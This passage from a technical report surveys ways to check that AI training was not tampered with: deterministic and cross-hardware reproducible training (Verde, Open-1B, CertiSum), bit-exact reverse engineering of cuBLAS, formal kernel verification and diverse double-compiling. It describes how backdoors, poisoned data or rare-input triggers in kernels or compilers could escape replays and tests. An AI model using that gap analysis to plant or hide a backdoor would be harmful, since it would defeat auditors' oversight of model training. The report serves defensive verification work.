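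In October 2026 NVIDIA's engineers described deterministic pretraining in Megatron Core, the core library of the Megatron-LM framework. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that it makes training in fp8 and 4-bit formats take 2% longer. The bits match only between runs with the same set-up, so this too is determinism. *Mixture-of-Kittens* (2026) describes a deterministic kernel, run on NVIDIA racks of 72 GPUs, for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks. The kernel either forces competing additions into a fixed order or, as DeepSeek does, collects the numbers in buffers before adding them.

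### How different machines reach the same bits

Reproducibility across different hardware takes more work. RepOps, a library from the company Gensyn, computes the same bits on CPUs, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs. Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn explain the conventions that make this possible.

The order of addition matters most. For Y = XW, RepOps can compute the 34 million entries of Y in parallel, but it adds the 4,096 products within each entry in the same order on every machine. It also always uses separate instructions to multiply and add, never a fused one. In the earlier bf16 example of 17 × 17 − 288, every machine would then compute 0 instead of the correct answer, 1. This error is acceptable in an audit, where agreement between machines matters more than the last bit of accuracy.

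In fp32, numbers within about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ of zero have fewer significant digits. Apple GPUs replace them with zero, while CPUs and NVIDIA GPUs keep them by default, so RepOps replaces them with zero everywhere. When dividing, a CPU rounds the exact quotient, while NVIDIA's software multiplies by a reciprocal, and the results can differ in the last digit unless the divisor is a power of two. Gensyn's code therefore computes every average of gradients with the same precomputed reciprocal.

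Two random number generators can produce different numbers from the same seed. Each platform has its own generator, and on a GPU the numbers also depend on how the chip splits up the work. RepOps computes the random number at position i directly from the seed and i, so any machine can produce the millionth number without producing the earlier ones.

The order of the training data must not depend on the number of GPUs either. Gensyn arranges the text in one long sequence of windows, and the seed and the data files determine that sequence. With 48 GPUs, numbered from 0, window 50 goes to GPU 2, because dividing 50 by 48 leaves a remainder of 2. A single machine can replay the step by processing the same windows one after another.

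The chips must also add up their gradients in a fixed order. NVIDIA's communication library, NCCL, picks an order that depends on the number of GPUs and how they are connected. When Donaghy and colleagues did the same additions on a single device, the result agreed with NCCL's to about one part in 100 billion, but not bit for bit. Their replacement adds the gradients of the eight GPUs in each machine in numerical order, then combines the six machines as

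((m₀ + m₁) + (m₂ + m₃)) + (m₄ + m₅).

A single computer can follow the same brackets.

### From logged rounding decisions to Verde

An earlier method kept the vendor's kernels and tried to remove the differences between their results afterwards. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, showed that three types of NVIDIA GPU produced different weights even with the same software, seed and deterministic settings. They then computed each layer in 64-bit arithmetic and rounded the result to fp32, which removed most differences in the last digits.

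A few differences survive because the trainer's and auditor's results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. If we round to whole numbers, for example, 2.4999 becomes 2 and 2.5001 becomes 3. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded any number close to a boundary, and the auditor copies that choice. With this log, every pair of GPU types produced identical weights for an image classifier with 23 million parameters and for GPT-2 with 117 million.

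The trainer took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long. The compressed log for GPT-2 took up about 20 megabytes per step with a batch of only 512 tokens. Since the log grows with the batch, it would take up about 180 gigabytes per step for the same small model with a batch of 4.7 million tokens.

The log also gives a dishonest trainer some freedom in rounding, but far less than a tolerance gives. In honest runs, the auditor had to copy only about 20 to 25 rounding choices per step, so a log that required many more would look suspicious. But the trainer and the auditor ran the same versions of PyTorch and NVIDIA's software, so a tampered cuBLAS would probably have made the same error for both.

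*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) introduced RepOps, which needs no log. The paper's system is for a customer who gives the same training job to two or more providers. If the results differ, a referee finds out who is wrong without repeating the run.

The providers first send the referee hashes (short fingerprints) of their saved checkpoints. In a run of 8,000 steps with 20 checkpoints, the first hash that differs narrows the dispute to 400 steps. Both providers repeat those steps with 20 finer checkpoints, which narrows it to 20 steps, then repeat those 20 to find the single step where they diverged. In total, they repeat about 5% of the run. They then send hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation in that step. At the first operation where these differ, the referee checks whether each provider used the right operation and the right inputs. If only the outputs differ,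 the referee recomputes that one operation, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

If only one provider had a tampered library, this procedure would find the altered matrix multiplication. If both had it, their results would agree and no dispute would arise. Arun and colleagues guarantee a correct result only if at least one provider is honest, and they warn against providers that could have the same fault, for instance because they use the same data centre.

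This version of RepOps worked only in fp32 and on one GPU at a time. On an A100, training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model took 67% longer with RepOps than with ordinary PyTorch. On the smaller T4, it took 374% longer. Both used fp32, so the comparison leaves out the speed that most training runs gain from lower precision.

### Open-1B, a training run that outsiders can replay

In September 2026 Gensyn released Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion parameters. Donaghy and colleagues trained it on 400 billion tokens with 48 H100 GPUs, in 80,957 steps and 27.8 days of computing. They published the data, the training code, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for every step.

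Gensyn has a commercial interest in such checks. It describes its network as a global market for computing power, and such a market needs a way to verify the work of suppliers that buyers don't trust. Gensyn also offers a tool for rerunning and checking a model's outputs, which Ortega, Decker and Boneville recommend to customers who pay someone else to run a model.

Open-1B avoids much of the rounding problem by using whole numbers. The large multiplications in its layers take 8-bit integers and add up the products as 32-bit integers. Each product is at most 16,384 in size, and the longest sum in the forward pass has 5,632 products, so the total stays below about 93 million, far under the 32-bit limit of about 2.1 billion. These sums need no rounding, so tensor cores can add in any order and get the same bits. The embeddings, the output layer, the normalisation steps and the loss still use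 floating point and need the fixed conventions.

To audit a step, one machine does the work of all 48 GPUs in turn. It computes each GPU's gradient, adds the gradients in the cluster's order, updates the weights and compares the hash of the result with the published hash. An NVIDIA GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary CPU can do this. A typical step took the cluster 28 seconds, so a single H100 would need about 22 minutes per step and more than three and a half years for the whole run. Donaghy and colleagues want many auditors to share the work. The weights are public only every 100 steps, so an auditor who picks a step in between would apparently have to replay every step since the last public weights.

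Donaghy and colleagues don't say how many steps anyone has audited, and no public count seems to exist. They did restart the run six times and compare hashes for the steps that were repeated. Those comparisons are evidence of determinism, since the cluster was repeating its own work. Rhyner and colleagues note that no replay on a different number of devices has been reported, although an audit on a single machine is such a replay.

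Training took 6.8 times as long as with ordinary PyTorch in bf16 on one machine with eight GPUs, and 5.2 times as long on six machines. The slowdown was smaller on six machines mainly because the cluster's slow network slowed PyTorch more. Neither figure includes hashing, which took about 6 seconds per step. With hashing on, as in the actual run, six machines processed 169,400 tokens per second. PyTorch without hashing processed 1,136,000, or 6.7 times as many.

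A reproducible bf16 version took 12.2 times as long as PyTorch on one machine, so Gensyn chose integers. After 400 billion tokens, however, the integer model's loss was about 0.2 higher than that of a bf16 model with the same design and data.

### Exact sums on AMD and NVIDIA chips

A fixed order of addition may suit some chips poorly. Exact sums don't need one, because the exact sum of a list is the same in any order and so always rounds to the same number. Rhyner and colleagues built their system, CertiSum, on this fact. It works with MXFP4, a 4-bit format in which each block of 32 numbers shares a power-of-two scale factor.

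A 4-bit number is a whole number no larger than 12 when counted in units of 0.5, so the product of two is at most 144. If all blocks have the same scale, a sum of 4,096 products is at most 589,824. fp32 can represent every whole number up to 16,777,216, so the products can be added in any order without rounding. Additions can round when the scales differ widely, because the largest products are then huge multiples of the smallest unit.

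CertiSum quickly computes an upper bound for each sum. If the bound is low enough, CertiSum keeps the result from the chip's fast 4-bit multiplication, and otherwise it recomputes the sum exactly. On educational web text, 99.2% of matrix multiplication results fitted within fp32's 24 binary digits. But the bound is rarely low enough for attention and most weight gradients, so CertiSum sends those straight to slower exact kernels.

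Rhyner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a model with 8 billion parameters, for 200 steps on AMD's MI350X and NVIDIA's GB200, using one GPU and then four. The losses, the fingerprints of every step and the final weights matched bit for bit between the two manufacturers' GPUs. With the manufacturers' own libraries, the losses differed from the first step onward, typically by about 1% and at most by 20%.

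At the larger input sizes, exact training took 12 to 60% longer per step than ordinary 4-bit training, but it was still up to 1.24 times as fast as training in bf16. These timings come from AMD GPUs only. The matching runs lasted only 200 steps and processed about 0.8 million tokens, fewer than Open-1B processed in a single step.

CertiSum's bound would not expose a tampered library by itself. The bound depends only on the inputs and shows that an honest kernel would not round. CertiSum then accepts whatever the kernel returned. Comparing that result with one from another manufacturer's chip or from a CPU program could reveal that it is wrong. The CPU program is easy to write when the sum is exact, because it doesn't have to copy the kernel's order of addition.

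### What a match proves about a tampered library

A bit-for-bit replay exposes any change, however small, in the steps replayed, unless the replaying code contains the same change. Because no error is allowed, an attacker can't spread a backdoor over thousands of steps in amounts too small to notice. The table shows which changes could still escape detection.

| System | Property | Where the bits match | Changes a replay could miss |
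|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4's training software | Determinism | Repeated runs and different batches | DeepSeek's own kernels |
| Megatron Core | Determinism | Repeated runs with the same set-up | cuBLAS, or any other library that both runs use |
| Method of Srivastava and colleagues | Reproducibility, with a log | Three types of NVIDIA GPU | PyTorch or NVIDIA software on both sides |
| Verde | Reproducibility | Different NVIDIA GPUs | RepOps, or NVIDIA's compilers |
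| Open-1B | Reproducibility | NVIDIA GPUs, Apple GPUs and CPUs | RepOps source code |
| CertiSum | Reproducibility | AMD and NVIDIA GPUs | CertiSum's own source code |

If a tampered ptxas had altered one of Open-1B's kernels, a replay on another NVIDIA GPU might repeat the alteration, because RepOps still relies on NVIDIA's compilers there. A replay on an Apple computer or a CPU doesn't use those compilers, so it would produce a different hash at the first altered step.

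Replaying steps can reveal tampering only if an altered step is among them, though. If a kernel altered only 250 of the 80,957 steps, 100 randomly chosen replays would have about a 27% chance of including one of them, and 1,000 replays would have about a 95% chance.

Replaying a training run doesn't reveal an error in source code that every machine shares. In an earlier training run, Gensyn's attention kernel returned zeros for the query gradients. Engineers found the fault while investigating a slow growth in the gradient that began after about 116 billion tokens. A replay would have matched, because every machine would have computed the same zeros. Someone could hide a deliberate error in RepOps in the same way. Donaghy and colleagues call the library proprietary, and auditors who can't read its source have to trust Gensyn much as others trust NVIDIA.

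A match doesn't show that the data or the recipe is harmless either. If the published data contained 250 poisoned documents, every replay would train on them and produce the same result. But auditors could search that data, and if they had replayed every step, they would know that nothing else went in. An attacker might also have chosen the seed for its effects. Open-1B's seed is 42, which programmers often pick out of habit, so there is little reason to suspect that anyone chose it for its effects.

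A mismatch isn't proof of tampering, because a faulty chip could also cause one. Engineers could use Verde's procedure to find the operation responsible and then recompute that operation with a third program.

### From 1.6 billion parameters to a frontier model

Training Open-1B took about 3.9 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter and token. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a paper by NVIDIA, puts the training of a frontier model at tens to hundreds of yottaflops, where one yottaflop is 10²⁴ operations. A run of 10 to 100 yottaflops is about 2,600 to 26,000 times as large as Open-1B's.

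The main obstacle is speed, because the original run has to use reproducible kernels from the start. At 5.2 times the normal duration, a 90-day run would take more than 15 months. With CertiSum's overhead at larger input sizes, a 90-day run in 4-bit arithmetic would take between 101 and 144 days. A laboratory might accept that, but CertiSum has not yet been shown to work beyond 200 steps and four GPUs.

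Replaying is cheaper, at least for a laboratory with its own cluster. Replaying one step in a thousand on hardware that takes five times as long would add about 0.5% to its computing costs. Outsiders would find it much harder. Open-1B's weights and optimizer state take up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a good laptop, but a model with a trillion parameters would need about 10 terabytes in the same formats.

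Slower communication between machines may also become a problem. Open-1B's fixed-order addition took 1.1 times as long as NCCL's with two machines and 3.5 times as long with six, partly because the method works best when the number of machines is a power of two. The method's speed on thousands of machines is unknown.

Laboratories could avoid slow kernels if they trained with the vendor's fast library and replayed steps with independent code that reproduced the library's arithmetic exactly. Yang and colleagues have written open kernels that match cuBLAS's matrix multiplications bit for bit on recent NVIDIA GPUs.

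## Can the closed code itself be inspected, rebuilt or replaced?

To reproduce cuBLAS's results bit for bit, an independent program needs to know the order in which the library adds numbers, which NVIDIA doesn't publish. In 2026 Yang and colleagues worked out that order by testing cuBLAS from the outside. Their experiments also serve as an inspection, because they show whether the library adds numbers as an untampered one would, at least on the inputs tested.

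### How experiments revealed the order of addition

cuBLAS can report which algorithm it would choose for matrices of a given size, but not where that algorithm cuts a long sum into parts or how it stores the subtotals. Yang and colleagues first recorded what the GPU did during a multiplication: how many kernels it started, how it arranged the threads and whether it reserved extra memory. This narrowed down the type of algorithm. They then gave the library inputs designed to expose the order of addition.

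These inputs make every product in a sum zero except 1,024, −1,024 and a number r, equal to 1/32,768. Just above 1,024, fp32 numbers are 1/8,192 apart, so 1,024 + r rounds to 1,024 and r is lost. The result is 0 if r is added to one of the large numbers before they cancel, and r if they cancel first.

In one experiment on the GB300, a Blackwell GPU, the sum had 576 products, numbered from 0. The tiny number r stayed at position 0 while the two large numbers moved along the sum in adjacent positions. The result was 0 when the first large number was at positions 1 to 191. From position 192 the result was r, except at position 383, where it was 0 again. The library must therefore have split the sum into three parts of 192 products. At position 383 the two large numbers were in different parts, so one of them absorbed r before they cancelled.

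Yang and colleagues record such details in what they call a descriptor. It contains the length of each part, the number format of the subtotals, the format in which the library adds them up, and the number of products that one tensor core instruction adds at a time. It omits settings that affect only speed, such as how a kernel divides the result into tiles. Two kernels with the same descriptor should return the same bits.

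Matrices can be any size, but cuBLAS chooses among a limited number of algorithms. Yang and colleagues listed the possible choices, partly by querying the library 8.25 million times, and recovered a descriptor for each. They then wrote Triton kernels that follow the resulting tables, one for each chip type and library generation.

Yang and colleagues compared these kernels with cuBLAS on the GB300, using 110,813 random matrix sizes in fp16 and ten random inputs for each size. Every bit matched for 110,753 sizes, and the other 60 differed because of a bug in cuBLAS. They also tested more than 600,000 sizes on each of two other GPUs, the H100 and the GB200, which is also a Blackwell GPU. About 99.8% of those comparisons matched, and they attribute the rest to the same bug. Their reported 100% match rate excludes these mismatches. They give the same rate for bf16, but their detailed counts cover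 only fp16 and fp8.

### A bug that drops part of a sum

One affected sum adds 8,648 products. cuBLAS processes them in steps of 64, which makes 135 full steps with 8 products left over. It divides the full steps among nine groups of threads, 15 steps each, and never adds the last 8 products. If every input is 1, the correct result is 8,648, but cuBLAS returns 8,640.

PyTorch's default fp16 test would accept that answer, because it allows a difference of about 8.6. Random inputs would expose the bug more easily, because if the products have random signs, the 8 missing products typically change the result by about 3%. An engineer would still have to test one of the affected sizes.

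The bug occurs in one cuBLAS algorithm, and only when the full steps divide evenly among the groups and there are fewer leftover products than groups. On the H100, this rule predicted every faulty result in 1.5 million multiplications for each of two library versions. In a separate test on the GB300, it explained 1,059 of 1,062 mismatches. PyTorch's ordinary multiplication never uses this algorithm, which may be why nobody had reported the bug. A deliberate error could depend on matrix size in the same way, without the library checking any data.

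### What a match proves

Every descriptor specifies an ordinary sum. A kernel that pushed its results in a chosen direction would not match any of them, so on the tested inputs cuBLAS did not skew its results within the error that a tolerance allows.

The tests can't rule out a branch that acts only on rare inputs. Suppose a kernel changed its result only when four particular 16-bit numbers appeared in a row. There are 2⁶⁴ (about 18 billion billion) such sequences. Even if each of the 1.1 million fp16 test inputs on the GB300 had contained 100 million random 16-bit numbers, the chance that any of them included the right sequence would have been about 1 in 170,000.

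A laboratory can partly avoid this problem by replaying training steps with the Triton kernels. This would compare the two libraries on the inputs that the run used, and any trigger in a replayed step would produce different bits. But these kernels still depend on ptxas and cover only matrix multiplication. For attention, Yang and colleagues describe the order of addition but have not built a matching kernel.

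### Proof instead of testing

A proof can cover every input, including the rare ones. XLA simplifies a model's graph with hundreds of rewrite rules, for instance by merging a padding operation into the convolution that follows it. Its developers test these rules but don't prove them correct, and they limit some, including the padding rule, to simpler cases. *TensorRight* (Arora, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examined 175 of the rules and proved 115 of them for arrays of any size and any number of dimensions. The number of dimensions matters because a rule that is correct for a list of numbers can be wrong for a table.

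These proofs cover the rules as mathematics but not the code that applies them. A malicious compiler like ImpNet could use only proven rules and still add a backdoor in a separate step.

Translation validation would be more likely to catch such a step, because it checks what the compiler did to a particular program. A tool turns the code before and after compilation into logical formulas, and a solver checks whether the new code can do anything that the old code did not allow. Alive2 does this for LLVM, and MLIR-TV does it for MLIR, a framework that many machine learning compilers are built on. Floating-point sums are hard for solvers, and Yang and colleagues note that MLIR-TV approximates them so the solver finishes in reasonable time. Neither tool checks what ptxas does to the code afterward.

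Other tools work on PTX, the lowest-level instruction set that NVIDIA documents publicly. Yang and colleagues wrote one that checks whether two kernels always return the same bits. It reads the PTX and builds a tree for each output number, showing which inputs the kernel adds, in what order and where it rounds. If the trees match, so do the results. They applied it to 51,152 compiled versions of 47 Triton kernels on the GB300, and whenever it classed two versions as identical, their outputs matched in tests on the GPU. However, it can class versions as different even when their outputs match. It sorted 2,720 versions of FlashAttention into 2,655 groups, although their outputs formed only 266.

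*Racer* (Vu and Tan, 2026) instead checks whether two kernels compute the same formula. Its tool runs the PTX with symbols in place of numbers. If one kernel produces (x + y)² and the other x² + 2xy + y², for example, algebra software shows that the two are equal. Since the formulas contain no rounding, the tool needs no tolerance, and even a tiny constant added to every result would show up.

Vu and Tan found 82 bugs this way in 23 libraries. Six of the bugs were too small for an ordinary test to detect. In one of these, the FlagGems library stores 1/√(v + ε), where v is a variance and ε a small constant, and later recovers v from it. The last step should subtract ε but adds it, so the recovered variance is too large by 2ε.

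The tool would miss a kernel that used the right formula but always rounded in a direction the attacker chose. Each proof also covers only the matrix sizes checked. Of 2,408 kernels, the tool proved 70.5% correct for at least one configuration and found nothing suspicious in their other configurations. It rejected 20.7% without running them, some because the path through the code depended on the data. Harmless kernels can have such paths, but so would many kernels with a hidden trigger, so reviewers can use the rejections to decide which kernels to inspect.

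*Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (Koska, Koska and Koska, 2026) presents a method that can handle such kernels. It describes PTX in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Language models can write the proofs, because a reader has to trust only Lean, the description of PTX and the statement of what the kernel should compute. The proofs are long, with 16,973 lines needed for a 98-instruction matrix multiplication for Hopper GPUs. Koska and colleagues wrote their test kernels by hand, since compiled code is harder to prove correct, and they ignored rounding.

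They state openly that their proofs assume ptxas and the chip work correctly, and the other PTX tools depend on the same assumption.

### Reproducible builds and diverse double-compiling

A reproducible build lets outsiders verify that a program comes from its published source code. The program's developers hold constant everything that could change the result, such as the compiler version, the order of the files and the dates stored in them. Several people then build the program independently and compare checksums with the official version. This could have exposed the XZ Utils backdoor, because a build from the public repository would have produced a different file from the official one.

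If everyone builds with the same tampered compiler, as in Thompson's attack, the checksums will still match. The computer scientist David A. Wheeler developed diverse double-compiling to detect such a compiler. Suppose C is the suspect compiler, S its published source code and T an unrelated compiler:

1. Compile S with C. An honest C reproduces itself exactly, but so does one with Thompson's backdoor.
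2. Compile S with T. The result, D, contains different machine code from C, because T translates differently, but it should behave as S describes.
3. Compile S with D.
4. Compare the result bit for bit with C.

If C matches its source code, S, then C and D are two versions of the same program, so they produce the same output when they compile S. If C contains a backdoor that is not in S, then D lacks it, and the final comparison fails. T doesn't have to be a good compiler, or even free of backdoors, as long as it doesn't contain one that targets C. A match shows that C corresponds to its source code, but someone still has to read that code to check it for backdoors.

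Outsiders can't apply either method to cuBLAS or ptxas, because both methods need source code that NVIDIA keeps private. NVIDIA's engineers could, for example by building ptxas with two unrelated CPU compilers and giving both copies the same PTX. The two copies would be different binaries, but they should produce identical GPU machine code.

To check NVIDIA's assembler, outsiders would need a second one written independently of the company. The two would assign registers and arrange instructions differently, so comparing their machine code would be pointless. But the kernels should return the same bits if both assemblers keep the order of addition, and a difference would be a reason to investigate.

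### Is there a second route to NVIDIA machine code?

In late 2026 only parts of such a route exist. The main obstacle is that NVIDIA doesn't document SASS in detail. A contributor to *Ptxas slow*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, advises against trying to replace ptxas without the company's hardware documentation. *PTXAS v13.0*, an unofficial guide based on reverse engineering, describes ptxas as a 37.7-megabyte program that shares no code with LLVM.

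Researchers have used NVIDIA's own tools to recover much of the missing information. *EoSS* provides instruction sets, validated on real hardware, for seven GPU generations from Volta to Blackwell. In *Learning Exact NVIDIA SASS Encoders with F2 Linear Algebra*, Gai (2026) released F2Asm, an open assembler for Hopper, Blackwell and the new Rubin GPUs.

F2Asm uses examples from NVIDIA's disassembler, which turns machine code into readable text. For each kind of instruction, it infers how the instruction's 128 bits depend on the register numbers and constants in the text, and it encodes only what those examples determine. Gai tested F2Asm on 3,225 compiled files, including 378 from cuBLAS and 283 from cuDNN, and it rebuilt all 3.4 billion bytes of executable code exactly.

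This also helps with inspection, because it shows that the disassembler's text leaves out very little, though Gai found a few gaps, such as instructions that differed by one bit but appeared as the same text. Exact rebuilding doesn't prove that the text correctly describes what the chip does, since a disassembler that consistently printed the wrong name for an operation would still pass the test.

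Nobody could read all of this code by hand, since Gai's test files contain about 213 million instructions. Wan, Tan and Tian (2026) translate SASS into LLVM's intermediate language so that existing auditing tools could examine it, and *CuLifter* (2026) has a similar aim. Both have to reconstruct information that ptxas discards, such as whether a register holds an integer or a floating-point number. A useful first step might be to search for matrix multiplication kernels that compare their input values with constants, which an untampered kernel would rarely need to do.

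F2Asm covers only the last step of ptxas's work and doesn't choose registers or schedule instructions. Every SASS instruction includes 21 control bits that manage timing, for instance by making the chip wait for an earlier result. If these bits are wrong, the kernel can use a number before it is ready and return a wrong result without an error message. *basalt sass* presents an open tool that checks these bits for Blackwell. Reviewers need such a tool because an attacker could corrupt a kernel by changing its timing without changing its arithmetic instructions.

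Two projects come closer to a complete route. *Reverse Engineering the CUDA Software Stack* (Stapleton, 2026) presents an independently written machine-code toolchain for the GB10, the chip in NVIDIA's DGX Spark desktop computer. The clusters on which laboratories train large models use other chips.

The other is NAK, an open compiler that produces NVIDIA machine code without ptxas. It is part of NVK, a driver from the open-source graphics project Mesa. NVK runs programs written for Vulkan, an interface used mainly for graphics. Mesa's *External Hardware Documentation and Resources* notes that the project doesn't use PTX. To use NAK, engineers would therefore have to rewrite their training kernels for Vulkan.

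NAK's support for the chips and instructions used in training is also incomplete. Mesa lists most NVIDIA GPUs up to the Ada generation as supported, along with consumer Blackwell cards, but not Hopper or data-centre Blackwell. Ekstrand wrote in *Mesa 25.2 brings new hardware support for Nouveau users* (August 2025) that Hopper support was mostly in place but untested, because most of the developers had no access to a Hopper GPU. Mesa 25.2 also gave NVK its first support for matrix instructions. airlied (2025) wrote in *ramalama/mesa* that catching up with NVIDIA would still take "a truckload of compiler optimisations".

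A second route doesn't have to be fast if engineers use it only for checks, and it may not need the newest matrix instructions. Fast kernels on data-centre Blackwell GPUs use the `tcgen05.mma` instruction. Yang and colleagues found that on the GB300 the older `mma.sync` returns the same bits as `tcgen05.mma` for fp16 and bf16, but different results for fp8. A simple compiler that supported only `mma.sync` could therefore replay training steps in fp16 and bf16.

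### Signatures, attestation and software inventories

A digital signature shows that a file hasn't changed since the vendor signed it. The vendor signs a checksum of the file with a secret key, and customers verify the signature with a matching public key. This protects against someone who replaces the file on a download server, but not against an employee who alters the library before the vendor signs it.

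Attestation applies the same idea to a running machine. Protected hardware records checksums of the software as it loads and signs the list, so a customer can verify remotely which driver a cloud company has installed. Hardware that measures software only at loading will miss a later change in GPU memory, such as the altered branch in Lin and colleagues' experiment. A software inventory, often called a software bill of materials, lists a product's components and their versions, which helps a laboratory find every machine that has a library known to be compromised.

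All of these identify a file without showing whether it is malicious. Rahaman and colleagues point out that signatures and reproducible builds authenticate a package but don't verify what it does to a model's numbers. Five malware scanners also did not flag the researchers' malicious extension, because the scanners' public rules don't cover this kind of attack.

Checksums are more useful against a tampered version made for a single customer. If NVIDIA recorded the checksum of every release in a public log that nobody could edit afterwards, a laboratory could confirm that it had received the same file as everyone else.

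### Source access and the reasons for secrecy

A vendor can also let selected customers read its source code under a confidentiality agreement. Microsoft has offered governments access to Windows source code on such terms since 2003. Reviewers still need to build the library themselves and compare the result with the released file, because the source they read may not match the code they run. There seems to be no public source-access programme for cuBLAS or ptxas, although large customers may have private arrangements.

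NVIDIA has commercial reasons for secrecy. Its libraries help its chips outperform those of competitors, and the libraries' source code would show how to get the most out of the hardware. If the machine code is undocumented, NVIDIA can also change it between chip generations without breaking other companies' tools. These reasons apply less to a confidential review than to open publication.

The cuBLAS manual's most direct assurance about the library's arithmetic is that it produces bit-identical results from run to run under fixed conditions, but a tampered library could do the same.

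### What replacement costs

DeepSeek wrote its own matrix multiplication library, which shows that a large developer can do without cuBLAS. Yang and colleagues' measurements give an idea of how much speed is lost by replacing it. The table compares cuBLAS with their bit-exact Triton kernels and with the Triton kernels that `torch.compile` generates without a fixed order of addition.

| Task | `torch.compile`, speed relative to cuBLAS | Bit-exact kernels, speed relative to cuBLAS |
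|---|---|---|
| Large multiplications | 61–88% | 56–93% |
| Small multiplications | 59–88% | 50–100% |
| A multiplication combined with the operation that follows it | 85–125% | 95–168% |

At these speeds, a large multiplication takes 8–79% longer with the bit-exact kernels than with cuBLAS. A version tuned for the GB300 reached 69–91% of cuBLAS's speed, which narrows the range to about 10–45% longer. The better results in the last row come from starting one kernel instead of two. Starting kernels took 82% of the time in the cuBLAS version of that test, so the advantage would probably shrink for the large matrices common in training.

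Replacement also takes ongoing work, because each generation of GPU needs new kernels, and every rewrite can introduce mistakes. The bugs Vu and Tan found were in open-source libraries, including 25 in FlagGems. A laboratory that replaced cuBLAS with an open library might reduce the risk of deliberate tampering but face more accidental errors.

Language models could reduce the work. *AI as a Compiler* (2026) describes a system that uses them to translate Triton kernels into PTX without the Triton compiler. On twelve kernels, the resulting code ran at 0.83 to 2.23 times the speed of the code Triton produced. The paper concludes that the approach needs much stronger verification. The PTX also still has to pass through ptxas.

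A laboratory could avoid ptxas for some of its work by moving that work to another manufacturer's chips. *SCALE Technical Presentation* (2026) describes a compiler that accepts CUDA source code and produces programs for non-NVIDIA GPUs. The compiler comes with substitutes for closed libraries such as cuBLAS, some rewritten and others based on AMD's rocBLAS. Engineers could use it to run their own CUDA kernels on AMD hardware as a check on NVIDIA's compiler. They would have to allow for rounding error unless both chips added and rounded in the same way.
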